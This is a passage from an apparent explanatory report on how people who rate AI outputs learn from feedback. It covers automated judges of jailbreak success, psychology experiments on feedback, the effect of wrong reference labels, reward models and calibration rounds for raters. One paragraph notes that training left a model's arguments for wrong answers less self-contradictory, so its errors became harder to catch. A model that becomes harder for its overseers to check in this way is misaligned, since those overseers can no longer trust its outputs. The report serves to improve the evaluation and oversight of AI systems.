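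Catching more successes would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If 2% of attacks succeed, a perfect hit rate would make 29% of flags correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% while keeping the hit rate at 90% would raise the share to 65%.

Wan and colleagues' human labels show how this works with real responses. They counted 48 successes and 992 failures:

| Automated judge | Successes caught | False alarms | Flags that were right |
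|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 13 | 45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 39 | 8 | 83% |

Llama Guard 3, a guardrail classifier from Meta, flagged nearly every successful attack and only 2% of the failed ones. Almost a third of its flags were still wrong, because failed attacks far outnumbered successful ones. Overall accuracy would hide this problem, since a judge that called every attack a failure would have matched the human label on 95% of responses. OpenAI's moderation tool matched it on 92%.

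Researchers can correct a reported attack success rate by subtracting the expected false alarms, but only if they know the false-alarm rate precisely. With a reported rate of 6.7% and a hit rate of 90%, the true success rate is 3.1% if the false-alarm rate is 4%, 2% if it is 5%, and 0.8% if it is 6%.

Having a person check the flags is often more practical. In the example with 1,000 attempts, she would read only 67 responses. If she had the same error rates as the automated judge but made her mistakes independently, she would confirm about 16 real successes and two or three false alarms, so 87% of the confirmed flags would be right. If the same harmless responses fooled both her and the automated judge, her check would remove far fewer false alarms.

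Finding the successes that the judge missed takes much more work. Only two of the 933 responses it didn't flag were successful attacks, so a rater who read a random 100 of those responses would probably find neither.

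## What feedback teaches when the right answer is known

Psychologists have long studied how feedback changes people's judgement, usually with tasks where the experimenter knows the right answer. Their results suggest how much raters could learn from reference labels if every label were correct.

### When quick judgements deserve trust

A rater who decides in seconds relies on intuition, a judgement that comes to mind before she can say what prompted it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when such judgements deserve trust. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuitive errors and Klein had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders.

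They agreed that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

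To develop this kind of skill, people need valid cues, which are features with a stable relationship to the outcome, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building probably shows signs that it is about to collapse, so a fire commander can learn them. A stock trader has much less to learn from, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that could predict how the price will change.

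Feeling sure is not good evidence of skill. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even if the information is poor. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

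### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if it provides plenty of accurate feedback on each judgement, and wicked if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell his example of a doctor in early 20th-century New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before making his prediction, and he was always right because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

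Hogarth and colleagues add that the cases people learn from must match the ones they will judge later. For instance, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed.

Raters can face the same problem. Suppose Maya, the rater in an earlier example, has an employer who reviews only the responses she flagged. She hears about her 30 false alarms but none of her 20 misses. Every correction is accurate, but together they encourage her to flag less, which would make her miss more.

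A kind environment can still be hard to predict. If the cues are weak, accurate feedback can teach someone to make the best use of them, but that person will still often be wrong.

### Telling human writing from AI writing

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to recognise AI writing when told only whether they were right. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts in many styles and asked it to continue each one. They then paired about 100 words of each continuation with about 100 words from the rest of the original. Because the researchers knew where every passage came from, all the reference labels were correct.

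The 254 participants, all native Czech speakers, each judged 17 pairs of texts. They said which text was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. One group saw the right answer after each pair, with both texts still on the screen. The other group saw only its results at the end.

People who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Only the feedback group improved during the session. Their odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair, so someone who started at 55% would reach about 74% by the 17th. The actual scores varied too much to show exactly when people learned.

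Experience with AI did not seem to teach the same skill, since people who often used language models were no better at the task than people who rarely did. The frequent users had probably read plenty of AI text, but without anyone testing whether they could recognise it.

### What people learned about false cues

Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume a person had written the easier text. A participant who always followed that assumption would have been right about 30% of the time.

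Feedback reduced this mistake but did not remove it. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times as high when the human text seemed easier to read as when the AI text did. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high. Always choosing the text that seemed harder to read as the human one would have scored about 70%, more than the feedback group's average.

People also seemed to expect AI models to write formally. Without feedback, they did better when the AI text was more static than the human text, with more nouns and fewer verbs, or read more like a prepared document. These differences had no statistically significant effect in the feedback group, and Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback corrected the stereotype.

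The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence on readability. The estimated effect of a prepared style was almost as large with feedback (0.28) as without it (0.33 on the same scale), although only the effect without feedback was statistically significant. The effect of readability, by contrast, differed between the groups by more than chance would easily explain.

Several people without feedback were wrong on most of their pairs. The researchers suggest that these participants stuck with a bad strategy that feedback would have led them to abandon. Luck may also have contributed, since if more than a hundred people each guessed on 17 pairs, a few would get four or fewer right.

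### Confidence with and without feedback

Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. But without feedback, people made more mistakes when they were more confident. When they chose 7, the highest level, they were wrong more than half the time.

With feedback, the most confident answers were usually right. But confidence still did not significantly predict accuracy across all seven levels (p = 0.086). Feedback therefore seems to have stopped confidence from being misleading without clearly making it reliable. The experiment also can't show whether anyone was well calibrated in the strict sense, because a confidence rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to a particular chance of being right.

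Each person took part in one session and wasn't tested again later, so we don't know how long the improvement lasted. All the AI texts came from one version of GPT-4o, and people may have learned to spot habits peculiar to it. In the example that Milička and colleagues reproduce, the model writes as a mushroom expert and begins sentence after sentence with "I love". Someone who learned to look for such repetition might do no better with a model that avoids it. Most participants were students or people who had volunteered for language experiments, and they may learn this task faster than others.

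### Learning what an AI's confidence means

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) studied whether people can learn to interpret an AI system's stated confidence. Their 200 participants watched moving dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was correct and immediately found out whether their judgement was right. Both colours had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful cue.

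The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but its confidence meant something different in each. Participants had to discover the best rule for themselves over 50 trials:

| AI's confidence | Best rule | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept answers above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept answers above 75% | 55% | 87% |
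| Underconfident | Accept answers above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept answers below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence, and ended up about as accurate as those in the standard condition. People using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end.

The reversed condition was much harder, because people had to learn that high confidence was a bad sign. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they were right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials. This group included 44% of participants in the reversed condition and fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

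To explain these results, the researchers used a model in which a person turns the AI's stated confidence, $c$, into their own estimate, $v$, of the chance that it is right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly its confidence affects their estimate. A negative $w$ means that they trust the AI less when it sounds surer. After each answer, the person adjusts both numbers:

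$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g-v) \qquad\qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

In these formulas, $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the two values of $\alpha$ determine how quickly the person learns. People learn more from surprising results because $g-v$ is then further from 0.

On average, participants started with a $b$ of 0.60 and a $w$ of 0.69. When the AI was 80% confident in an answer, someone with those values would give it an 83% chance of being right. If the answer is wrong and both learning rates are 0.18, $b$ falls to 0.45 and $w$ to 0.48. The next time the AI is 80% confident, the person gives its answer a 75% chance of being right.

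In the reversed condition, $w$ had to fall below zero. It reached an average of −2.15 among the people who learned but ended at about 0.01 among those who didn't. So the second group had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned that it was a bad one.

The task used an unusually reliable cue, since someone who knew the best rule could be right 97% of the time. In Steyvers and colleagues' earlier study, the language models' internal confidence was a much weaker cue, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on a scale where this one would score above 0.99. People would probably need more practice to learn from such a weak cue, because it would often be wrong even when they interpreted it correctly.

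### Feedback after each item or after a batch

In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025), Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues asked students to sort 600 patterns into two categories by trial and error. The first experiment used rectangles of green dots that varied in size and density. For some students, size alone determined the category, so they could find and state a simple rule. For others, the category depended on a combination of size and density that was hard to describe.

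Some students heard a tone after every answer, high if they were right and low if they were wrong. Others heard the tones only after each batch of six. The researchers also tested a rule with two parts, such as "short, upright lines belong in one category and all other lines in the other". The table shows accuracy in the last 100 trials, with repeated experiments on separate rows:

| What determined the category | Patterns | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback |
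|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Dots | 85% | 84% |
| A combination that is hard to describe | Dots | 82% | 71% |
| The same kind of combination, first repeat | Dots | 84% | 70% |
| The same kind of combination, second repeat | Dots | 82% | 70% |
| A two-part rule | Dots | 76% | 72% |
| A two-part rule, repeated | Dots | 75% | 72% |
| A two-part rule | Lines | 82% | 74% |

Deferred feedback greatly reduced accuracy when students had to combine features without a simple rule, but hardly affected accuracy on the one-feature task. The true reduction was probably larger, because the researchers excluded students who scored below 60% in the last 100 trials. In the first experiment, this excluded eight of the 24 students who received deferred feedback on the combined features, but only two of the 20 who received immediate feedback.

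Deferred feedback also reduced accuracy on the two-part rule for lines, even though that rule is easy to state. This counts against one theory, which holds that people have two learning systems. The first tests rules that people can state and remember until feedback arrives, while the second links what they see to a response and needs feedback almost at once. With dots, the effect of deferred feedback on a two-part rule was small enough to be due to chance. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the material as well as the kind of rule, and that existing theories don't easily explain why.

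The deferred feedback also contained less information. Students heard the high tones for all their right answers first, followed by the low tones for their mistakes, so they couldn't tell which patterns they had got wrong. Someone testing a rule can learn from a score of six out of six, but learning from individual patterns requires knowing which answers were right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that delay alone impairs learning. A rater who receives the right answer for each item the next day may learn more than one who immediately receives only a total score.

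### Right or wrong, and why

Outcome feedback is information about the right answer. Cognitive feedback explains how the cues relate to the right answer or how the person has been using them. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) compared three kinds of cognitive feedback, which fit the lens model described earlier.

Task information shows a rater which cues predict the right answer, for instance that source quality predicts accuracy but a confident tone does not. Cognitive information describes how she judges, perhaps that she gives tone and sources equal weight. Functional validity information measures how well her judgements match the truth, such as a correlation of 0.48 between her scores and the answers' accuracy.

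In an experiment reported in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, Balzer, Hammer and colleagues found that task information was the essential part of cognitive feedback. If the same is true of rating, telling a rater that she relies on tone will not help much unless she also learns that tone is a poor guide.

In an experiment by Adelman (1981), cognitive feedback led to better judgements than outcome feedback when the task's content gave people no hint about how the cues worked. This was true even when the cues predicted the answer perfectly.

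When a cue is less reliable, it can take many right answers to learn how well it predicts accuracy. Suppose 70% of responses with citations are accurate, compared with 60% of those without. By the usual statistical standards, a rater would need to check about 350 responses of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 90% and 50%, about 17 of each would be enough. Someone who has already analysed the data can tell the rater either result in one sentence.

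General advice may still work better with examples. Milička and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues, who tried three ways of training people to recognise AI text. One group read about useful and misleading cues, and the other two got explanations along with either examples or labelled pairs of texts to compare. Accuracy rose in all three groups, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the group that saw examples. Clark and colleagues gave the training before the test, so we can't tell from their results whether explanations work better than right-or-wrong feedback after each text.

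Guidance about what to look for can improve a judgement without any feedback. In *When to Consult Your Intuition*, Klein describes how Kahneman changed the Israeli army's interviews with recruits. Interviewers had given only an overall impression, which predicted little. Kahneman had them first collect facts about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and then give an overall rating. That rating predicted a recruit's success as well as the new objective scores did.

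*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a review that combined 607 results, found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. An average person who received feedback would therefore do better than about 66% of people who did not. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, and it did not seem to matter whether the feedback was positive or negative.

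The review proposes that feedback can direct people's attention to the details of a task, to their motivation or to themselves. A rater who hears only that her score is low may worry about losing her job instead of looking more closely at the next response.

### From these tasks to judging helpfulness and harm

Checking facts is the part of rating that most resembles these experiments. An employer can look up whether a cited article exists and tell the rater the answer. With enough examples, she may learn which kinds of citation are most likely to be invented.

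Harm is more difficult to verify. An employer can tell a rater whether a response broke a rule, but that answer usually comes from another person, who may be wrong. When a response might help someone build a weapon, a specialist can check the instructions, but nobody is likely to find out what a real user would have done with them.

The best evidence of whether an answer was helpful would often come from the user. Someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap soon knows whether the advice worked, but the rater doesn't find out. If two answers differ only in style, feedback can teach a rater only which one other people prefer.

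Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among livestock judges and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced court judges and personnel selectors. Raters can examine many items that do not change while they look at them, as grain inspectors do, but they may never learn how the option they rejected would have turned out, which is also a problem for personnel selectors.

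A person can be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They warn that good feedback on some tasks can make professionals overconfident about others. A rater who has learned to spot factual errors may feel just as sure when she judges harm, even if nobody has tested her on that.

Even a well-learned cue may stop working when the model changes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model's arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory after training, so a reader who had learned to look for contradictions would have caught fewer mistakes. Raters therefore need feedback on responses from the models they are judging now, since practice on older models' responses may teach them to look for flaws that have become rare.

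## How label errors limit what feedback can teach

An employer who checks raters' verdicts against imperfect labels will mark some correct verdicts as wrong and approve some mistakes. How often this happens depends on the raters' accuracy, the share of wrong labels, and whether the raters and the labels tend to be wrong about the same items.

### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose a rater answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference labels is wrong. Suppose also that her mistakes and the label errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong about an item because its label is wrong. Her verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

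$$\text{agreement} = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + a(1-2\varepsilon)$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, a perfect rater therefore matches $1-\varepsilon$ of them. When 15% are wrong, a perfect rater matches 85%, a rater who is 90% accurate matches 78%, one who is 70% accurate matches 64%, and one who guesses matches 50%. At that error rate, an employer who required 90% agreement on a 100-item test would reject a perfect rater about nine times in ten.

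An employer who knows the label error rate can work backwards from agreement to accuracy:

$$a = \frac{\text{agreement} - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The estimated accuracy depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, which is usually a rough estimate itself. Agreement of 78% implies an accuracy of 85% if 10% of the labels are wrong, 90% if 15% are wrong, and 97% if 20% are wrong. The formula can also give an impossible answer. If $\varepsilon$ is estimated at 15% and a rater matches 92% of labels over thousands of items, her accuracy would have to be 110%. Either she is making some of the same mistakes as the labellers, or the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is too high.

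### False corrections

A rater receives a correction whenever her verdict differs from the label. The share of these corrections that are false is:

$$\frac{a\varepsilon}{a\varepsilon + (1-a)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

| Rater's accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong | 25% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 29% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% | 41% | 57% |
| 90% | 32% | 61% | 75% |

Corrections become less trustworthy as the rater improves. If 15% of labels are wrong, a rater who is 70% accurate receives 360 corrections per 1,000 items, and 105 of them are false. When she is 85% accurate, the same as the labels, half of the corrections she receives are false. At 90%, she receives 220 corrections, and 135 are false.

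Once a rater is more accurate than the labels, believing every correction would make her worse. If she replaced each disputed verdict with the label, her accuracy would be 85%, a large gain for someone who started at 70% but a loss for someone who started at 90%. Approval is much safer to believe, because when the label agrees with the 90% rater, she is right 98% of the time.

### The cost of telling raters apart

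Random label errors shrink the expected gap between two raters' scores, though they don't change which rater is expected to score higher. Raters who are 90% and 80% accurate score ten points apart on average when every label is correct, but only seven points apart when 15% of labels are wrong. The scores also vary more by chance, because both are closer to 50%.

The table shows how many items each rater must judge for an employer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% significance test and giving each rater separate items:

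| Labels that are wrong | Expected scores | Items for each rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% and 80% | 196 |
| 5% | 86% and 77% | 288 |
| 15% | 78% and 71% | 604 |
| 25% | 70% and 65% | 1,372 |

If each item takes two minutes, a test comparing two raters takes each of them about six and a half hours with perfect labels, and about 20 hours with 15% of labels wrong. If both raters judge the same items, the test with wrong labels needs only about 408 items, or about 14 hours per rater, because a wrong label affects both scores equally when the raters give the same verdict.

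The same shrinkage makes it harder to tell whether training works. A rater whose true accuracy improves from 80% to 90% gains only seven points on the employer's records, and chance variation could easily hide that gain in a weekly check of 50 items.

### What happens to confidence

Label errors also make a well-calibrated rater look overconfident. If 15% of the labels are wrong, the verdicts she is 95% sure of, and gets right 95% of the time, will match the labels only 81.5% of the time. Her 80% verdicts will match 71% of the time, and her 60% verdicts 57% of the time. Even verdicts she could prove would match only 85% of the time.

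If the employer grades her with the Brier score, she will score better if she understates her confidence. On items where she is 95% sure, reporting 95% would earn an average score of 0.169 against these labels, while reporting 81.5% would earn 0.151 (lower is better). She would learn to report how often the label will agree with her instead of how often she is right.

This makes her reports less useful to anyone looking for mistakes. After training on these labels, she would report 84.3% confidence in a verdict with a 1% chance of being wrong and 81.5% in one with a 5% chance. The second verdict is five times as likely to be wrong, but few people could reliably express such a small gap on a rating form.

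### One-sided errors

Labellers sometimes make one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose half the responses in a set are harmful, and the labellers overlook a fifth of those but never call a harmless response harmful. A rater with a $d'$ of 1.5 and a neutral cut-off misses 23% of the harmful responses and flags 23% of the harmless ones. She is right 77.3% of the time but matches the labels only 71.9% of the time.

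She can raise her agreement with the labels by flagging fewer responses. Agreement is highest at a cut-off of 0.34, where it rises to 72.9% but her accuracy falls to 76.1%. Her skill, measured by $d'$, has not changed, but she now misses 34% of harmful responses, so the feedback has rewarded her for missing more harm.

Corrections can be lopsided even if labellers err at the same rate in both directions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful and labellers mislabel 15% of each kind. Then 135 harmless responses are labelled "harmful", and 15 harmful ones are labelled "harmless". A perfect rater would receive 150 false corrections, 135 of them for supposedly missing something harmful. She might reasonably conclude that she should flag more, even though her cut-off is already right.

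### Errors on hard items

Labels with an average error rate of 15% can be nearly all right on easy items and useless on hard ones. Suppose 6.25% of labels are wrong on 800 easy items and half are wrong on 200 hard ones. If a rater judges 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones correctly, she mainly needs help with the hard ones, where the labels are useless as feedback.

She would receive about 185 corrections, 100 of them on hard items. She can learn nothing from those 100, because her verdict on a hard item has a 60% chance of being right whether or not the label agrees with it. More than half her corrections are therefore noise, and they concern the judgements she most needs to improve.

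### Errors that raters and labellers share

Feedback does more harm when the same feature misleads both the rater and the labellers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that confident falsehoods make the rater and the labels each wrong on 55% of hard items but only 5% of easy ones. When the employer tells the rater she got a hard item right, she was actually wrong 60% of the time.

If she then learned to spot the falsehoods and became 95% accurate on hard items too, her overall accuracy would rise from 85% to 95%, but her agreement with the labels would fall from 82.5% to 81.5%. An employer who saw only agreement might think she had got slightly worse and send her for retraining.

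The lens model separates this kind of error from random noise. When label errors are unrelated to the cues, they weaken every correlation with the truth by the same proportion:

$$\text{measured achievement} = G\,R_e\,R_s \times r$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the labels and the truth. If the labels contain only random error, $r$ is the square root of their reliability. Labels with a reliability of 0.67, which three labellers might produce, give an $r$ of 0.82 and reduce the measured achievement of the rater in the earlier example from 0.61 to 0.50. Her consistency ($R_s$) does not change, and with enough items neither does the measured match between her weights and the best ones ($G$). The measured $R_e$ falls, so the task looks less predictable than it is.

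Shared errors affect $G$ instead. Suppose only source quality predicts accuracy, but the labellers also give a confident tone half as much weight as source quality. A rater who ignores tone has a true $G$ of 1, but her $G$ measured against the labels would be 0.89. If she adopted the labellers' habit, her true $G$ would fall to 0.89 and her measured $G$ would rise to 1. An employer who analysed these labels to learn which cues matter would tell raters to trust a confident tone.

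### Learning from feedback that is sometimes wrong

Psychologists have run several experiments in which feedback is unreliable, though none with people judging AI outputs. In many of them, the researchers made the outcome uncertain instead of mislabelling it, but the two can look identical to the learner. For example, a cue that is always correct, paired with labels that are wrong 15% of the time, produces the same feedback as a cue that is correct 85% of the time, paired with perfect labels.

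In *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity*, Wang, Christie and colleagues (2016) tested how reliable a cue must be before people discover it. Each of 107 students played 400 rounds. In each round, the student opened one of three boxes, saw how many tokens two computer players had put in it, and guessed which player had won. Only one box was informative, and it predicted the winner 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of the time, depending on the student's group.

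When the player with more tokens in that box usually won, students in the 95% and 100% groups quickly learned to open it, while those in the 75% and 85% groups improved only slightly. Students in these last two groups who did open the right box followed it about 85% of the time, so their main difficulty was working out where to look. When the player with fewer tokens usually won, the 75% and 85% groups hardly improved.

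With 15% of labels wrong, a cue that is right 95% of the time appears right only 81.5% of the time. Label errors could therefore turn a cue that people find quickly into one they mostly miss. But each condition had only 13 or 14 students. They earned course credit regardless of their score, so raters with money at stake might search harder.

Wang and colleagues also describe probability matching, a habit of choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be right instead of always choosing the better one. If a cue is perfect but 15% of labels are wrong, a rater who always follows the cue is 100% accurate. A rater who matches probabilities goes against the cue 15% of the time, so her error rate is 15%, the same as the labels'.

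In *What is in the feedback?* (2015), Bakic, De Raedt and colleagues gave each participant feedback that was more reliable for some pictures than for others. Forty-five students had less than a second to decide which of two keys went with a picture. One key was always correct for some pictures and correct 80% of the time for others. For the rest, each key was correct half the time. Students learned the 80% pictures more slowly than the fully reliable ones. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since anyone who always pressed the better key for an 80% picture would match the feedback only 80% of the time.

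The students were also less sure of what they had learned when the feedback was less reliable. On average, they rated their certainty at 83 out of 100 for the reliable pictures, 73 for the 80% pictures and 36 for the random ones. We would expect this pattern if people judge their knowledge by how often the feedback agrees with them. The experiment was mainly about mood, but making students happy or sad did not affect their accuracy.

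Making feedback more reliable doesn't always help people learn. *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task* (2026) notes that in earlier studies people learned about uncertain signals more easily when the feedback contained no randomness. In its own task, which required people to add up evidence from several cues, feedback that always rewarded the side with more evidence did not improve learning. Adding up many cues may be hard enough that other obstacles matter more than noise in the feedback.

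### When feedback contradicts what people know

A rater who can see that she is right may be able to ignore a false correction. In *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed 48 students two short vertical lines for a twentieth of a second and asked whether the lower line was to the left or right of the upper one. Half the trials had large, obvious offsets and correct feedback. The other half had medium or small offsets, always to the left, and the researchers reversed the feedback on these either 80% or 20% of the time. They then stopped giving feedback.

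| Offset | Feedback reversed | Accuracy at the start | Late in the feedback stage | At the end, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 80% | 77.5% | 48.3% | 72.5% |
| Small | 80% | 46.7% | 24.2% | 49.2% |
| Medium | 20% | 89.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Small | 20% | 74.2% | 78.3% | 90.0% |

Feedback that was usually wrong taught people to give the wrong answer, and their accuracy on small offsets fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. Feedback that was wrong a fifth of the time did not visibly reduce accuracy. Answers to the large offsets hardly changed in any group, so the wrong feedback did not affect how people judged cases they could see clearly. Accuracy also recovered without any accurate feedback on the difficult trials.

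Each group had only 12 students, and the groups started at different levels, possibly because the reversed feedback had already affected the first block. For the 80% groups, the researchers used the block with the lowest accuracy, which exaggerates the fall. An error rate of 80% is far above any plausible average for reference labels, but it could occur within one type of item, such as confident falsehoods that fool most labellers.

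False summary scores can also do harm. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues had students estimate how many of eight answers they had got right, then gave half the students a score that contradicted their estimate. These students' accuracy on small offsets fell from 97.9% to 77.1%, while accuracy stayed above 93% among those whose scores were close to their estimates. A rater who receives a misleading weekly score may likewise start to doubt good judgements without knowing which ones the employer disputes. A third experiment, without the easy trials, is hard to interpret because accuracy fell in both groups.

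Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, tested something closer to a false correction. Columbia University students answered general knowledge questions and said how confident they were. The computer then showed them a true or false answer in red, which they had to memorise. After a test on the red answers, they had to give the true answer to every question.

In an experiment with 24 students, those who first answered correctly were right again 99% of the time when the red answer was true and 69% when it was false. When the researchers repeated this with 40 students and twice as many questions, the figures were 95% and 87%. False answers therefore made students lose some correct knowledge, but they kept most of it, especially when they had been confident.

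People whose first answer was wrong had no such protection. If the red answer was also false, they ended up giving the true answer only 2% or 3% of the time. The more confident they had been in their original mistake, the better they remembered the red answer, whether it was true or false. So a confident but mistaken rater might be unusually ready to accept a wrong label if it gives her a new reason for an answer she can't check.

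The students knew they had to remember the red answers for a test, and the computer did not present those answers as corrections. An employer who tells a rater that an answer is incorrect may be more persuasive. Raters also rarely judge the same item again, so a false correction harms them by changing the rule they apply to the next item. A test of remembered facts does not measure that harm.

### When people know the feedback may be wrong

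Warning raters about bad labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because people don't discount unreliable feedback perfectly. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026), 204 people repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw the result directly. One of three computer characters reported it, and participants knew whether that character told the truth 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

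People learned most from the honest character, but they also learned a little from the one that was truthful half the time, whose reports were no more informative than a coin toss. They were about five percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after that character reported a win than after it reported a loss, and this lowered their accuracy. Participants knew the 50% figure, but nobody had told them that it made the reports worthless. A smaller experiment with 104 people did not show the same effect.

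People learned from both unreliable characters' reports of wins but showed no clear sign of learning from their reports of losses. They seem to have believed the good news and treated the bad news as a lie. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that a simple habit of repeating choices could produce a similar pattern, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

A skilled rater would have good reason to behave this way. If she is 90% accurate and 15% of labels are wrong, she should believe approval and doubt most corrections. A rater who is only 70% accurate would be wrong to do the same, since 71% of the corrections she receives are deserved. Neither rater can tell from her agreement score alone which case applies to her. Raters also seldom know which labels to doubt, whereas the participants knew how reliable each report was.

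### The comparison with reward models

Developers routinely train reward models on noisy preferences, which suggests that people should be able to learn from them too. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that the usual method treats each preference as probabilistic. The method therefore already allows for some cases where the lower-scoring output is preferred, and an occasional wrong label looks like one of them.

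Label errors increase the number of comparisons needed to detect a pattern, which is a bigger problem for a human rater than for a model. Suppose responses with working citations win 60% of comparisons. If 15% of the labels are wrong, they appear to win 57%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the win rate from 50%, someone would need about 194 comparisons with perfect labels or 398 with these errors. A model trained on 20,000 comparisons has more than enough in either case. A rater who gets feedback on 20 comparisons a week would need about ten weeks with perfect labels or twenty with the errors, assuming she remembered every result and was looking for this pattern.

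People also don't weight their results equally. In the learning rule that Li and Steyvers used, each result shifts a person's estimate in proportion to how surprising it was. Suppose a rater trusts a cue 90%, and each result moves her trust a tenth of the way towards 100% or 0%. One false correction lowers it to 81%, and she needs seven confirmations in a row to get back above 90%. If the cue is perfect but 15% of labels are wrong, she gets fewer than six confirmations on average between false corrections, and her trust keeps fluctuating around 85%.

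Label errors affect even a reward model. If one response truly wins 90% of the time, the gap between the two scores should be 2.20. With 15% of labels wrong, it appears to win 78% of the time, and the estimated gap is 1.27, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. The better response still gets the higher score, but the gap understates how much better it is. This may be one reason Yeh and Li's chatbots scored higher after the researchers removed suspicious labels.

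More data is no help at all against shared or one-sided errors. A larger dataset only teaches the model the labellers' bias more precisely.

### Automated judges under the same ceiling

Researchers often test an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. If 15% of those labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score only 85%. A judge that makes many of the same mistakes as the labellers could also score 85%. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that the usual measures can show that a model matches people but not that it outperforms them.

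Calderon and colleagues propose comparing the AI judge with individual people. Researchers have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, then leave out one person at a time and check whether the AI judge or the missing person agrees more closely with the others. If the judge does well enough against at least half the people, the researchers can justify using it. On nine of the paper's ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed. The test allows for the higher cost of human labels, so a judge can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

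This comparison avoids the ceiling when people's errors are independent. If each person is wrong on 15% of items, two people agree on 74.5% of items, while a perfect judge agrees with each person on 85%. The difference shows the judge's advantage without a correct set of labels.

Shared errors reverse the result, and a perfect judge then agrees with people less often than they agree with each other. On hard items that 55% of people get wrong, two people agree 50.5% of the time, but a perfect judge agrees with each of them only 45%. If a test contained mostly such items, the perfect judge would look worse than the people it was meant to replace.

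## Training raters and improving the feedback they get

Employers can train raters before the real work begins, and they can improve the labels they later use to correct the raters. Training often includes a calibration round, in which raters score the same items separately and then compare and discuss their scores. The round teaches raters to apply the rubric in the same way, not to match their confidence to their accuracy, which is another meaning of "calibration".

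### A calibration round from start to finish

In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) wanted human scores for testing AI judges that listen to customer-support conversations, so they prepared three raters who did not know the product.

Each rater first scored the same five recordings alone. The form covered eight qualities, such as how clearly the voice agent spoke and how well the sound held up during interruptions. It described what a 1, a 3 and a 5 meant for each quality. For speaking rate, a 5 meant the agent matched the caller's pace perfectly, and a 3 meant it kept an acceptable pace without adapting.

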